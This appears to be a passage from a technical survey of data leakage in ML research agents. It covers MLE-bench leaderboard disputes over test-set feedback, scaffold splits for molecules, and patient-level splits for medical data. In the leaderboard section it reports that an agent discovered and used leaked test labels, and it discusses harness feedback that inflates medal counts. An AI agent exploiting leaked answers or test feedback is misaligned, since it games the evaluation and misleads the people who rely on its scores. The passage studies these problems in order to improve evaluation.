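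|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 84.2% | None |
| 2 | 86.3% | 84.6% | None |
| 3 | 87.1% | 85.2% | Bronze |
| 4 | 87.6% | 84.8% | None |

An agent without test information submits the fourth model, which has the best validation score, and wins no medal. If the harness stops the run at the first medal, the third model is the latest and has the best validation score so far, so the agent wins bronze. An agent that sees the test scores can also tell that the second model was better than the first and the fourth was worse than the third, and it can build its fifth model on the third.

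*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) measures feedback in bits, by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers in each round. With 1,000 test examples and 100 submissions, the totals are:

| Feedback | Possible histories | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test accuracy after each submission | 1,001^100 | 997 bits |
| Medal flag after each submission, search continues | 2^100 | 100 bits |
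| Medal flag that ends the run | 101 | 6.7 bits |

The last row is so small because the run can only end at one of the 100 submissions or finish without a medal. Until it ends, the agent gets the same answer every time, so the flag cannot change which models it submits.

Stopping a run at its first medal can still raise the medal rate a great deal, because the run succeeds if any submission along the way was good enough, which is close to an oracle result. Most of what Toledo and colleagues' agents gained from test scores came from choosing better final submissions, and a flag that conveys fewer than seven bits could capture much of that gain. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how many extra medals an agent might win, although it is a good guide to how far the agent could overfit the test set. Nobody has published how much the rule helped KAPSO.

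### A separate table or more columns

timeleft-- proposed putting every entry back on one board and adding columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback to the existing ones for running time and language models. In timeleft--'s view, the main board had never been a fair comparison. Entrants had used anything from one older V100 graphics processor to two H100s, and had run their agents for 12 to 36 hours. Some agents searched the web for winning solutions, and others came with a library of recommended models. timeleft-- argued that without experiments isolating each factor, there was no reason to think test feedback mattered more than the rest.

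In 2025, Toledo and colleagues isolated the effect of test feedback and found that it raised medal rates by at least 9.4 points. Their tasks were easier and their language model older, so the figure may not apply to LoongFlow or Disarray. But the top three entries on the main leaderboard were within two points of each other, so a gain even a quarter as large would be enough to reorder them.

The benchmark's rules also treat hardware and test-set feedback differently. The maintainers recommend 24 hours and a single A10 GPU, but allow other set-ups, such as two H100s, if entrants report them. The benchmark's designers deliberately left the score out of the tool that agents may use to check a submission, so an entrant whose search reads the test score has bypassed a restriction. AtrixTang had similarly argued in the LoongFlow thread that disclosing a practice does not make it a valid way to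 measure generalisation.

timeleft-- has more support on outside knowledge. Jin and colleagues had an agent extract advice from 148 Kaggle contests and gave it to another agent working on 12 different ones. They left out any contest that the 12 could have influenced. The advice still raised the second agent's normalised test score by 123.9%. If legitimate advice can help that much, an agent that finds the winning solution to its own contest has an even larger advantage. Jin and colleagues note that papers on agents with web search do not report blocking pages that contain winning solutions. Some teams exclude the benchmark's contests by name, but a later edition of a contest may reuse the earlier winner's code, as happened with the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

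The best argument against the separate table is that it gives new entrants a reason to disclose less. The two entries moved there were LoongFlow, whose code was public, and Disarray, whose team had reported its use of feedback, while teams that published nothing kept their places.

More columns would not remove this problem, because somebody would still have to find out what belongs in them. But a column would let the maintainers mark an entry as unverified when nobody can check it, whereas with two tables they have to treat it as either clean or not. They could also have combined the two ideas by using a separate table for test feedback and adding an "unverified" mark to the main one.

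### One command in an entrant's code

The discussion of BenMyoung's submission shows how much work such a check can take. The submission, Cobra Agent from the company Dalpha, would have taken first place on the main board. Its team said that it had selected submissions only by internal cross-validation and that no test scores had guided the agent.

After other users asked for evidence, the team published code from five contests. One of those users, snl3576, noticed that Cobra's tool for checking submissions ran the full grading command instead of the official validity check. The published code discarded the grading output and returned only "valid" or "invalid", but it relied on a function the team had not published, so readers could not be sure where the scores went.

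BenMyoung replied that the team had started with the full command because it was easy to access and useful for debugging, and that the agent never saw a score or medal. A run might call the tool fewer than five times or more than 20. The team did not publish the logs that snl3576 had requested. If the team's account is accurate, the agent learned no more than it would have from the official tool. But the team's logs contained the grading results, and outsiders could not check the team's claim that nothing else read them.

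A user called pjwb-hue raised a different question, about Cobra's result in a contest to put the cells of a programming notebook in order. Cobra scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the 0.853 required for bronze. The best of the other agents had reached 0.836. According to pjwb-hue, the published code shared six design choices with the solution that won the original contest in 2022, and it used a different language model from the one the team had named earlier. The team had already warned that models varied between runs. pjwb-hue acknowledged that a language model trained on public Kaggle pages could have reproduced the winning design from memory. Neither a ban on test feedback nor a column disclosing its use would detect such contamination of the language model.

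### Answers in the task files

Some of the benchmark's tasks also contain test answers that an agent can find without any help from its harness. The maintainers list known faults in 11 of the 75 contests, and in four of these the files given to the agent reveal the answers. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired three of the four, which use kidney images, phone positions and gesture recordings. In the fourth, agents predict whether a Reddit user who asked for a free pizza received one. The data include a field for the giver's username, which the maintainers say makes perfect prediction trivial, and they recommend dropping the contest.

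An agent that exploited all four leaks could add up to 5.3 points to its medal rate, enough to lift an entry past several rivals on the main board. An agent can exploit a leak without the entrant intending it. The gesture leak came to light in 2025, when an entrant reviewed its agent's logs after a perfect score and found that the agent had discovered and used the labels.

The other listed faults are less serious. In three contests the top and median human scores are so close that a tiny improvement can decide a medal. The rest include missing molecular structures, missing columns in a sample file and test labels with the wrong range.

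While the repairs were on hold, the maintainers asked new entrants to include the faulty contests in their totals. This kept old and new entries on the same tasks, but any new agent could still find the answers. The maintainers planned to release all the repairs together as a second version of the benchmark, in another OpenAI repository, with a column showing which version each result came from. They would then archive the old leaderboard and replace it.

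### The leaderboard in late 2026

On 24 April 2026, a month after issue 138, the maintainers posted a note pausing new submissions. Jin and colleagues say the pause was meant to make results fair and comparable. Dalpha closed its pull request the next day, then reopened it on 27 April to wait for the new criteria.

In May, warlockee (2026) submitted results anyway, to put them on record, in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*. The submission first discloses that the harness did not expose signals from the held-out test set to the agent during its runs. Read literally, this would still allow a harness to pick the final model by its test score, or stop at the first medal, as long as it didn't show the agent those signals. warlockee partly addresses this by adding that Orze selected its submissions using cross-validation alone.

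The 90.91% also depends on a swapped contest, which a statement about feedback would not reveal. The figure represents 20 medals in 22 contests, but one of those medals, a gold, was for Spaceship Titanic, which is not on the official Lite list. warlockee left out the official contest on New York taxi fares, explaining that the grader had inverted its scores and returned no medal. On the official list, with no medal for taxi fares, the result is 19 out of 22, or 86.4%.

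In October, Jin and colleagues described the leaderboard as still paused, and Brilliantov and colleagues reported that the original preparation scripts still had the four faults they had fixed for their own experiments.

Researchers disagreed about whether to use the old entries. *EurekAgent* (2026) compared its agent on seven contests with baselines from the leaderboard, including two of the disputed Famou-Agent results. Its agent won medals in six contests, while each Famou-Agent entry averaged five. If Famou-Agent did have test feedback, the comparison favored Famou-Agent, but a lead of one contest from a single run is weak evidence in any case. *ScienceFlow* (2026) also compared its results with the official entries. *Praxist* (2026) did not, because the entries came from runs under different conventions. It compared only systems run on all 75 contests with the same pool of hardware and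 the same grader, which removes the differences in equipment that timeleft-- complained about.

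## Molecules: splitting by chemical scaffold

A test score on molecules can be too high even when nobody has seen the answers, because the test set may contain near-copies of molecules in the training set. This differs from the leaderboard dispute, which was about test answers reaching an agent's search. Chemists prevent such overlap between the sets with group splits, usually by putting all molecules that share a scaffold in the same set, much as a hospital can keep all of a patient's scans in one set.

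### Near-copies in a random split

When a molecule looks promising, chemists make many variants that differ from it by a few atoms. Most variants behave much like the original. A random split scatters each family over the training, validation and test sets, so a model can score well by copying the answer for each test molecule from its closest relative in the training set. Copying is little help to a chemist looking for a new kind of drug, who needs predictions for molecules without close relatives.

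Researchers measure how close two molecules are with fingerprints, which list the small groups of atoms in each molecule. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of groups they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has 40 groups, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

*Lo-Hi* (Steshin, 2023), a drug discovery benchmark, counts a molecule as new if its similarity to every training molecule is below 0.4. The limit comes from an earlier study in which 143 experts from drug regulators compared 100 pairs of molecules. At a similarity of about 0.4, half of the experts considered a pair dissimilar. By this standard, 76% of the test molecules in a random split of ESOL, a common solubility dataset, are not new.

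### How a scaffold split works

The usual definition of a scaffold comes from Guy Bemis and Mark Murcko, who published it in 1996. A scaffold split has four steps:

1. Divide each molecule into rings, linkers (the atoms that connect rings) and side chains.
2. Remove the side chains. The rings and linkers that remain are the scaffold.
3. Put all molecules with the same scaffold in one group.
4. Assign each group as a whole to the training, validation or test set.

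Aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen each have a single benzene ring with different side chains. All three therefore have benzene as their scaffold and belong to the same group.

Suppose ten molecules fall into four scaffold groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the target is 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The program goes through the groups from largest to smallest. It puts each group in the training set if there is room, otherwise in the validation set if there is room, and otherwise in the test set.

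| Group | Room in training (limit 6)? | Room in validation (limit 2)? | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 molecules | Yes, 4 in total | | Training |
| 3 molecules | No, it would make 7 | No, it would make 3 | Test |
| 2 molecules | Yes, 6 in total | | Training |
| 1 molecule | No, it would make 7 | Yes, 1 in total | Validation |

The training set gets 6 molecules, the test set 3 and the validation set 1. A program that only checks whether training and validation together stay within 8 would put the group of three in validation and the single molecule in the test set. No assignment of these four groups gives exactly 6, 2 and 2.

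With thousands of scaffolds, the sizes come much closer to the target, but the order in which groups are assigned still matters. Taking the largest groups first fills the training set with common scaffolds and leaves mostly rare ones for validation and testing. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) instead shuffles the groups before filling an 80:20 split, and repeats this 200 times. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) puts any group with more than 10% of the data in the training set, so that no single scaffold can dominate the test set.

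Repeating the split is worthwhile because a single scaffold split can give an unrepresentative result. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) tested a method that gives a set of possible answers for each molecule. Across ten scaffold splits of the same data, the set included the right answer for as few as 38% and as many as 80% of the molecules in the rarer class.

### An agent loop scored on new scaffolds

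The agents in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (June 2026) developed their models on scaffold splits. The study covers 36 endpoints (properties to predict, such as solubility, toxicity or how long a drug stays in the body) from three public suites, TDC, MoleculeNet and Polaris. For each endpoint, the researchers kept an outer test set out of the search and split the other molecules 80:20 by scaffold. The agents' reward came from their scores on the 20%.

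All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started from a strong baseline, a decision-tree method with a fixed set of chemical features. Separate searches changed the features, the model code or the training data. Before each trial, the harness restored all files outside the area under study, so the researchers could trace a gain to one kind of change. The TDC searches ran for about 100 trials each, and the others had a target of 30.

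When a search was over, the researchers certified its result as follows:

1. Choose the version with the best average validation gain across the suite.
2. Freeze its code and data.
3. Retrain it on the same 80% of the molecules.
4. Score it once on the outer test set and compare it with the baseline there.

For each endpoint, they then chose the frozen version with the largest validation gain of the three, or kept the baseline if no gain exceeded 0.005, meaning a score 0.5% better than the baseline's.

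| Suite | Endpoints | Average validation gain | Average test gain | Better on test | Worse on test | Baseline kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDC | 22 | 0.054 | 0.013 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| MoleculeNet | 10 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Polaris | 4 | 0.066 | 0.042 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 33 changes that looked good on validation, 21 improved the test score and 12 made it worse. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the test score, at least 21 would raise it about 8% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the changes help. Across all 36 endpoints, the average gain was 0.048 on validation and 0.016 on the test, about a third as large.

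Much of the gain that remained came from a few endpoints. On TDC, the score for predicting which drugs the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down rose by 0.172, more than half of the suite's total gain. On MoleculeNet, the gain came from FreeSolv, a small data set on how readily molecules dissolve in water. The other nine endpoints averaged a slight loss. The Polaris result is more convincing because all four endpoints improved, by between 0.019 and 0.080. An ordinary automated search over model settings, with the same number of trials, gained only 0.006 to 0.010 there.

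The drop in gain from 0.041 on validation to 0.003 on the test came from the search over model code on TDC. The researchers attribute it to picking the best of 100 trials, but in their record of the search, most of the gap was already there by the sixth trial. At that point the validation gain was 0.021 and the test gain was −0.014, a gap of 0.035, compared with 0.038 at the end. After that, the validation gain rose by 0.020 and the test gain by 0.017, so most of the later improvement carried over to the test.

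If luck had driven the search throughout, the gap should have kept widening. Luck in the first few trials could explain a gap that opens early and then stays the same, since most of the inflation comes from the first few models compared. Another possible explanation is that the early changes suited the validation scaffolds better than the test scaffolds, a gap that more trials would not widen. A single scaffold split is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

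Agents that may add outside data can bring in test molecules by accident. The harness therefore removed any added molecule that was already in the benchmark or had a similarity of 0.9 or more to a test molecule. It rejected the whole file if it contained more than 5% of the test molecules. This stopped three additions that would have brought in 64 to 89% of the test molecules for their endpoints.

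The limit of 0.9 is much looser than Steshin's 0.4, and the filter did not compare scaffolds, so an agent could add molecules with the same core as a test molecule. Such data may be legitimate, but a gain from them is not evidence that the model can handle an unseen scaffold. On Polaris, outside data that passed the filter raised the validation score by 0.022 but lowered the test score by 0.019, probably because the data came from different kinds of laboratory tests.

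### How much the scores fall

Switching from a random split to a scaffold split can raise prediction error a lot or hardly at all, depending on the property. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), the switch raised a fingerprint model's error by 83% on FreeSolv, 38% on ESOL and only 4% for lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for oil over water. According to the paper, the last increase is small because lipophilicity depends mainly on small groups of atoms, which recur on many scaffolds.

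Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report an even clearer exception in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to find HIV inhibitors among 41,127 molecules. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an active molecule above an inactive one, fell only from 0.854 with random splits to 0.832 with scaffold splits. They also compared 11 strategies for choosing which molecules to test in the laboratory. Only one of the 55 pairs of strategies changed order between random and scaffold splits (Kendall correlation 0.964).

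Ten of the 11 strategies used predictions from the same random forest, which makes the stable ranking less surprising. The small fall in AUC could mean that the model predicts well on new scaffolds, or that the scaffold split was not much harder than the random one. Steshin's analysis of the same HIV data supports the second explanation. In MoleculeNet's recommended scaffold split, 56% of the test molecules still have a close relative in the training set.

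### Close relatives on different scaffolds

Replacing one carbon atom in a ring with nitrogen, or adding another ring, creates a new scaffold even if the rest of the molecule stays the same. A scaffold split can therefore put two closely related molecules on opposite sides of the split. Basu and Chakraborty used generic scaffolds, which ignore the types of atoms but still change when a chemist adds a ring.

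Other data sets have the same problem as the HIV data. In a scaffold split of data on the liver enzyme CYP2D6, Steshin found that 78% of the test molecules had close relatives in the training set. The figure was at least 88% for the MolData benchmark. In *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, Guo and Ding (2026) used 11,301 molecules tested against the cancer target EGFR and measured how similar each held-out molecule was to its nearest training neighbour. The average similarity was 0.80 with random splits and 0.70 with scaffold splits. It fell to 0.46 when they grouped molecules with similar fingerprints and held out whole clusters.

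Scaffolds are hardly useful as groups for some collections. The molecules in *KinDEL* (2024), a very large library of potential drugs, have about 300,000 different scaffolds, many of which occur only once. The most common is plain benzene, which reveals little about what the molecules have in common. *KinDEL* uses clusters of similar fingerprints instead.

Steshin's Hi split is named after "hit identification", the search for a first active molecule. It enforces the limit of 0.4 directly, using a network that links any two molecules with a similarity above 0.4. Separate pieces of the network could go to different sets, but about 95% of the molecules belong to one connected piece. An optimisation program therefore looks for the fewest molecules whose removal breaks the network into parts of the required sizes. To save time, it first merges similar molecules into clusters.

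A simpler method is to make a scaffold split and then delete every test molecule that is too close to the training set. On the HIV data, this would discard 5,851 molecules (14.2%), while Steshin's program discards 1,598 (3.8%). For molecules tested against the dopamine receptor DRD2, the simpler method would discard 17.0% and Steshin's program 1.5%.

Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024), in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*, also argue for stricter splits. They recommend compressing each molecule's fingerprint to a few numbers with UMAP, clustering the molecules, and holding out whole clusters. A later version of their study, *UMAP-clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, compares three models on 60 sets of cancer-cell data, with about 33,000 to 54,000 molecules each. All three models did much worse on UMAP splits than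 on scaffold splits.

*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports two objections to UMAP cluster splits: the compression keeps only part of the information about similarity, and the clusters can differ greatly in size, which makes scores less stable. In *Chemical space separation*, Reimer, Do and Green (2026) argue that both scaffold and UMAP splits are closer to random than people think.

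A split can also be too hard. The survey cites earlier work in which splits with very dissimilar test molecules underestimated a model's performance on future molecules, while splits by date estimated it most accurately. Most public data sets lack the dates needed for such a split.

Every new split also breaks the comparison with older results. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened with Tox21, a toxicity contest that ended in 2015. The contest's original test set contained many molecules without close relatives in the training set. MoleculeNet replaced it with new splits, removed training molecules and changed how the data represented missing answers, so results from the two versions are not comparable. On the original test set, the 2015 winner still had the highest score among the methods the paper compared.

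### Testing on remote molecules

In July 2026, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, introduced a split that tests models on structurally remote molecules. They describe each scaffold group by its typical physical and chemical properties, such as size and polarity. Two distances then determine how remote it is: r, its distance from the centre of the data, and d, its average distance from the ten nearest groups. After converting both to ranks between 0 and 1, they calculate

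q = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d).

The groups with the highest q form the test set, which contains about 20% of the molecules. The next 10% go to validation and the rest to training. For comparison, the researchers made ordinary scaffold splits with the same proportions. In both kinds of split, they divided molecules without rings into groups of at most 50 similar molecules, whereas a conventional scaffold split puts them all in one group because they have no scaffold.

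Across six endpoints, the median rise in error compared with the scaffold split was 87.0%. The paper also gives a figure of 61.4%, which comes from averaging the scores over repeated runs before calculating the rise. Error rose on all six endpoints under both methods.

Zheng and colleagues also tried Steshin's method and DataSAIL, another program that reduces similarity between sets. The AUCs for the three endpoints that all four splits could handle were:

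| Endpoint | Scaffold split | Steshin's split | DataSAIL | Remote molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the blood-brain barrier | 0.879 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.409 |
| Absorption in the intestine | 0.717 | 0.691 | 0.412 | 0.538 |
| Liver injury | 0.811 | 0.760 | 0.682 | 0.584 |

The splits are difficult in different ways, so a model that passes one may fail another. The DataSAIL split was the hardest for intestinal absorption, while the remote molecules were the hardest for the other two endpoints. Two of the scores are below an AUC of 0.5, the level expected from random guessing.

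### Why validation should be as hard as the test

An agent optimises for whatever its validation set rewards. Suppose it has two models whose accuracy depends on whether a molecule has a close relative in the training set:

| | Close relative | No close relative |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% |
| Model B | 85% | 70% |

If 80% of the validation molecules have close relatives, A scores 88% and B scores 82%, so the agent chooses A. If only 10% of the test molecules have them, A scores 63.5% and B scores 71.5%. This selection gap of 8 points is not due to chance, so a larger validation set would only make the agent more confident in choosing A.

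Steshin ran an experiment on this mismatch. The test molecules all had a similarity of 0.4 or less to the development data. Steshin divided the development data into training and validation sets, once by scaffold and once by the stricter method, and used each validation set to choose the settings of a decision-tree model. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, for which higher is better:

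| Data | Validation split | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRD2 | Scaffold | 0.872 | 0.663 |
| DRD2 | Strict | 0.603 | 0.677 |
| HIV | Scaffold | 0.189 | 0.078 |
| HIV | Strict | 0.069 | 0.084 |

Scores on the scaffold validation sets greatly overstated test performance, and on the HIV data the validation score was more than twice the test score. Scores on the strict validation sets were much closer to the test results. Using the strict sets also led to slightly better models, but the differences of 0.014 and 0.006 are too small to be conclusive. The search covered only 30 combinations of settings for one type of model, which left little room for a bad choice. An agent that can switch to a completely different method could make a worse choice.

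In Guo and Ding's comparison of model families on 26 endpoints, classical methods, mostly decision trees, came first in 73% of comparisons with random splits, 48% with scaffold splits and 21% with cluster splits. An agent with a random validation set would therefore tend to choose a family that often loses on molecules less similar to the training set. However, the neural networks had an unfair advantage, because Guo and Ding reported each network's score at whichever point in training gave the best held-out result. When they averaged the last three rounds of training instead, the neural networks won less often.

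Zheng and colleagues' split puts the most remote groups in the test set and the next most remote in the validation set, so the two sets are mismatched by construction. On the blood-brain barrier task, the model had a validation AUC of 0.805 and a test AUC of 0.409. Only 14% of the most remote fifth of the test molecules could cross the barrier, but the model gave molecules in that fifth an average 91% probability of crossing. An agent watching the validation score would have had no warning of this. A different model, a graph neural network, reached an AUC of 0.659 on the same test set.

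*Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (Ajala, Ashimiyu-Abdusalam and Adesina, 2026) swapped the roles of the validation and test sets. It limited similarity to the training set to 0.4 for test molecules and 0.55 for validation molecules, then monitored training on the stricter test set and reported final scores on the easier validation set. The best AUC, 0.731, therefore applies to molecules with a similarity of up to 0.55 and doesn't measure performance under the 0.4 limit.

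The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to use the same splitting rule twice, first to separate the test set and then to divide the rest into training and validation sets. The closed-loop study did this for Polaris. But seven of the ten MoleculeNet endpoints had random test splits, so the agents trained for a harder problem than the one they were tested on. The seven include FreeSolv, the source of the suite's gain.

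A validation set that is harder than the test can also lead to the wrong choice, because it penalises models that make good use of close relatives, which is sometimes what a chemist needs. Steshin's benchmark includes a second task, in which a model must rank close variants of one known active molecule. A support vector machine, a classical method, was the best model on two of the three data sets for this task. On three of the four data sets with new molecules, the same method did no better than giving every molecule the same score. The two tasks use different measures of success, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that validated only on new molecules would probably have discarded the best model for ranking variants.

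## Medical records and scans: splitting by patient

Medical data usually has clear groups, since all of a patient's scans and visits belong together, whereas chemists can disagree about which molecules are related. Researchers who split the data by scan instead of by patient can get test scores that are much too high.

### How a model recognises a patient

Ten scans from one examination normally share one diagnosis. If a model learns what a patient's brain looks like and that the patient has Alzheimer's disease, it can label that patient's other scans correctly without learning anything about the disease. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compares the individual patterns in a 3D scan to a biometric signature. In microscope images of blood cells, a model may also recognise how the laboratory stained one patient's sample. According to *A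 Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), this may partly explain why later papers reported near-perfect scores on a leukaemia data set, while entrants in the original contest had only modest scores.

In the earlier example of 100 patients with ten scans each, suppose a random split puts 800 scans in the training set and 200 in the test set. For each test scan, an average of 7.2 of the same patient's nine other scans are in the training set. The chance that all nine are in the test set is about four in ten million.

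The resulting inflation can be large, and it varies widely. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports that Yağış and colleagues found that random splits of brain MRI slices inflated test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29 to 55% on four data sets. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) covers three collections of OCT scans, which show thin layers of tissue such as the retina. Splitting by image raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model, on every collection. The increase ranged from 0.07 to 0.43, so readers can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

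The two kinds of split put different scans in the training and test sets, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of recognising patients. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) therefore adds an experiment that keeps the test slices fixed and changes only which patients supply the training slices. In the study of eye photographs, a random split can put one of a patient's eyes in the training set and the other in the test set. As a similar safeguard, the researchers score both models on the same two groups of test images, one with the fellow eye in training and one from patients neither model was trained on.

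Removing duplicate images does not solve the problem either. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined a popular Kaggle collection of brain scans, part of which comes from 3,064 slices of just 233 patients. Of the test images they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from patients who also had images in the training set. When they deleted the 460 test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set, average accuracy changed by only about 0.009. This is weak evidence about the effect of patient overlap, because most of the remaining traceable test images still came from patients in the training set.

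### What ten scans per patient are worth

A split by patient puts 80 of the 100 patients in the training set and 20 in the test set. The test set still has 200 scans, but they contain less information than 200 scans from different people, because a model that fails on one of a patient's scans will probably fail on the others too.

Let m be the number of scans per patient and r the correlation between the model's errors on two scans of the same patient. Compared with independent scans, the variance of the average score is larger by a factor of

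1 + (m − 1)r.

In the factor 1 + (m − 1)r, the 1 is the scan's own variance, and each of the patient's other m − 1 scans adds r. With ten scans per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 200 scans are equivalent to 200 / 5.5, or about 36, independent ones.

| Correlation r | Independent scans that 200 scans are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
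| 1 | 20 |

For a model with 80% accuracy and r = 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.8 percentage points to 6.6. More scans of the same patients hardly help. Even a thousand scans from each of the 20 patients would be equivalent to only about 40 independent scans. Adding 20 more patients with ten scans each would double the effective number of scans from 36 to 73.

Validation sets effectively shrink in the same way, which makes lucky models a bigger problem. If an agent submits 100 equally good models with independent errors, the best validation score on 200 independent scans will be about 7 points too high. If the 200 scans come from 20 patients, it will be more than 16 points too high. Guarantees like the one for the one-bit Ladder also assume independent examples. When every patient has the same number of scans, an organiser can keep the guarantee valid by using the number of patients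 as n.

### A patient-level split, step by step

1. **Link the identifiers.** Give each person one identifier, even if they have different record numbers at two hospitals. Public copies of a data set may have lost the identifiers altogether. Vangala's team recovered them by matching images to the original release.
2. **Divide the list of patients.** Draw the training, validation and test patients from this list. If the outcome is rare, draw separately from patients who ever had it and patients who never did.
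3. **Move all of a patient's records together.** This includes repeat visits, both eyes and every slice of a scan. A split by date alone is not enough, because a patient who returns next year would be on both sides.
4. **Cut each history at the moment of prediction.** Leave out test results and discharge dates that a doctor would not have had yet.
5. **Fit the preprocessing on training patients only.** If the program fills in missing blood pressures with an average, it should calculate that average from the training patients and use the same number for everyone else. The same applies to scaling, the choice of features and alarm thresholds.
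6. **Check the result.** No identifier should appear in more than one set.

An agent that creates its own validation set has to repeat steps 2 to 5 inside the data it receives. Otherwise its validation score will be inflated even if the organisers split off the test set correctly.

The same fault can occur with data from people who aren't patients. One task in MLE-bench, the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, uses recordings from a speech recognition contest. The benchmark's maintainers list as a known issue that its preparation script doesn't keep the test speakers out of the training and validation data. An agent's model can therefore learn a test speaker's accent and microphone before the test.

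The leak is probably weaker than in medicine, where knowing the patient often reveals the diagnosis, because knowing the speaker does not reveal which word they said. The maintainers do not estimate its size. An agent cannot correct the test set, but it can validate on speakers who are not in its training set. That would give a better estimate of performance on new speakers, but might make the agent choose a model that does worse on this test.

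### HealthAgentBench

In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 75 medical tasks. Eleven of the tasks require building a prediction model within an hour. In six of these 11, the agent predicts from hospital records whether a patient will receive a first diagnosis of a condition such as pancreatic cancer or lupus. In the other five, it predicts how long patients with one type of cancer will survive.

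The agents receive labelled training data, while the test patients' outcomes stay in a separate container that only the grading program can open. The harness turns off web tools and blocks internet access except to the language model. In the survival tasks, patient identifiers are meaningless codes, and agents may not use their values or order to make predictions or choose a model. Hospitals often issue record numbers in sequence, so an ordinary number could reveal when someone became a patient.

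The diagnosis tasks also keep only the first prediction date for each test patient, so each patient counts once and the effective sample size doesn't need to be reduced for repeated records.

To pass a diagnosis task, an agent has to match the AUC of a reference model that counts events in each patient's record. To pass a survival task, it has to beat two standard survival models on all three measures. Each agent had one attempt per task:

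| Agent | Diagnosis tasks passed | Survival tasks passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6-sol | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 | 3 | 7 |

All five failed survival runs put patients in the right order of risk more often than both reference models. They failed on the integrated Brier score, which measures prediction error over time (lower is better). In these tasks, a prediction of 900 days counts as certainty that the patient will be alive until day 900 and dead afterwards. The score is roughly the share of time for which the model is wrong about whether the patient is alive, so a model can rank patients well and still score poorly by predicting too many or too few days for everyone.

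Liu and colleagues report the agent's own validation result for one of the five. Claude Opus 5 measured an error of 0.2568 for its lung cancer model, under the passing threshold of 0.2614, but the error on the test patients was 0.2681. The researchers recalculated the score with the agent's own code and got the official result, which rules out a mistake in the formula. They blame the step that converts risk scores into survival times.

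The threshold is hard to compare with the agent's 0.2568 because the threshold is the better reference model's error on the test patients, while 0.2568 is the agent's error on its validation patients. If the test patients were harder to predict, the reference model might have had a lower error on the validation patients, perhaps lower than the agent's. An agent can check this by fitting both reference models on its own training patients and scoring them on the same validation patients as its model.

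Liu and colleagues give no validation scores for the other four runs, and say only that some failures occurred despite favourable validation scores. In two of the four, both by GPT-5.6-sol, the agent's own scoring code contained small mistakes. These mistakes did not cause the failures, because the final predictions also missed the threshold when scored with the agent's code.

Six diagnosis runs failed too, all on AUC. In one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 split its validation data by patient but still scored only 0.898 for pancreatic cancer, against a reference of 0.920. Even with patients split, validation in these tasks can include information from after the prediction date, because the organisers cut the test patients' histories at that date but leave the training and validation patients' histories complete. A hospital visit that began before the date may end after it, and an agent that uses the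 end date gives its model information it will not have in the test. Liu and colleagues found this fault in code for predicting heart attacks.

### Auto-MD-bench

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, October 2026), a second benchmark, examined more than the main score. It tested four agents on 15 medical prediction tasks, with three runs per task and up to 12 hours per run. All four used the language model Qwen3.8 Flash. Codex worked freely, and Autoresearch was Codex with instructions based on Karpathy's loop. AIDE and AI Scientist v2 used tree search. The agents designed their own validation and saw no test outcomes or test scores until development was over.

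The researchers kept each patient's repeat visits in the same set. One task, for example, is to predict which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its data covers 101,766 hospital stays, and all of a patient's stays are in either the training set or the test set.

To average over tasks, Zhou and colleagues rescaled each score so that uninformative predictions get 0 and perfect ones get 1. An AUC of 0.75 becomes 0.5. They also measured calibration, meaning whether 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% really have the outcome. For most tasks they sorted predictions into ten bins and calculated

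calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − y_b|,

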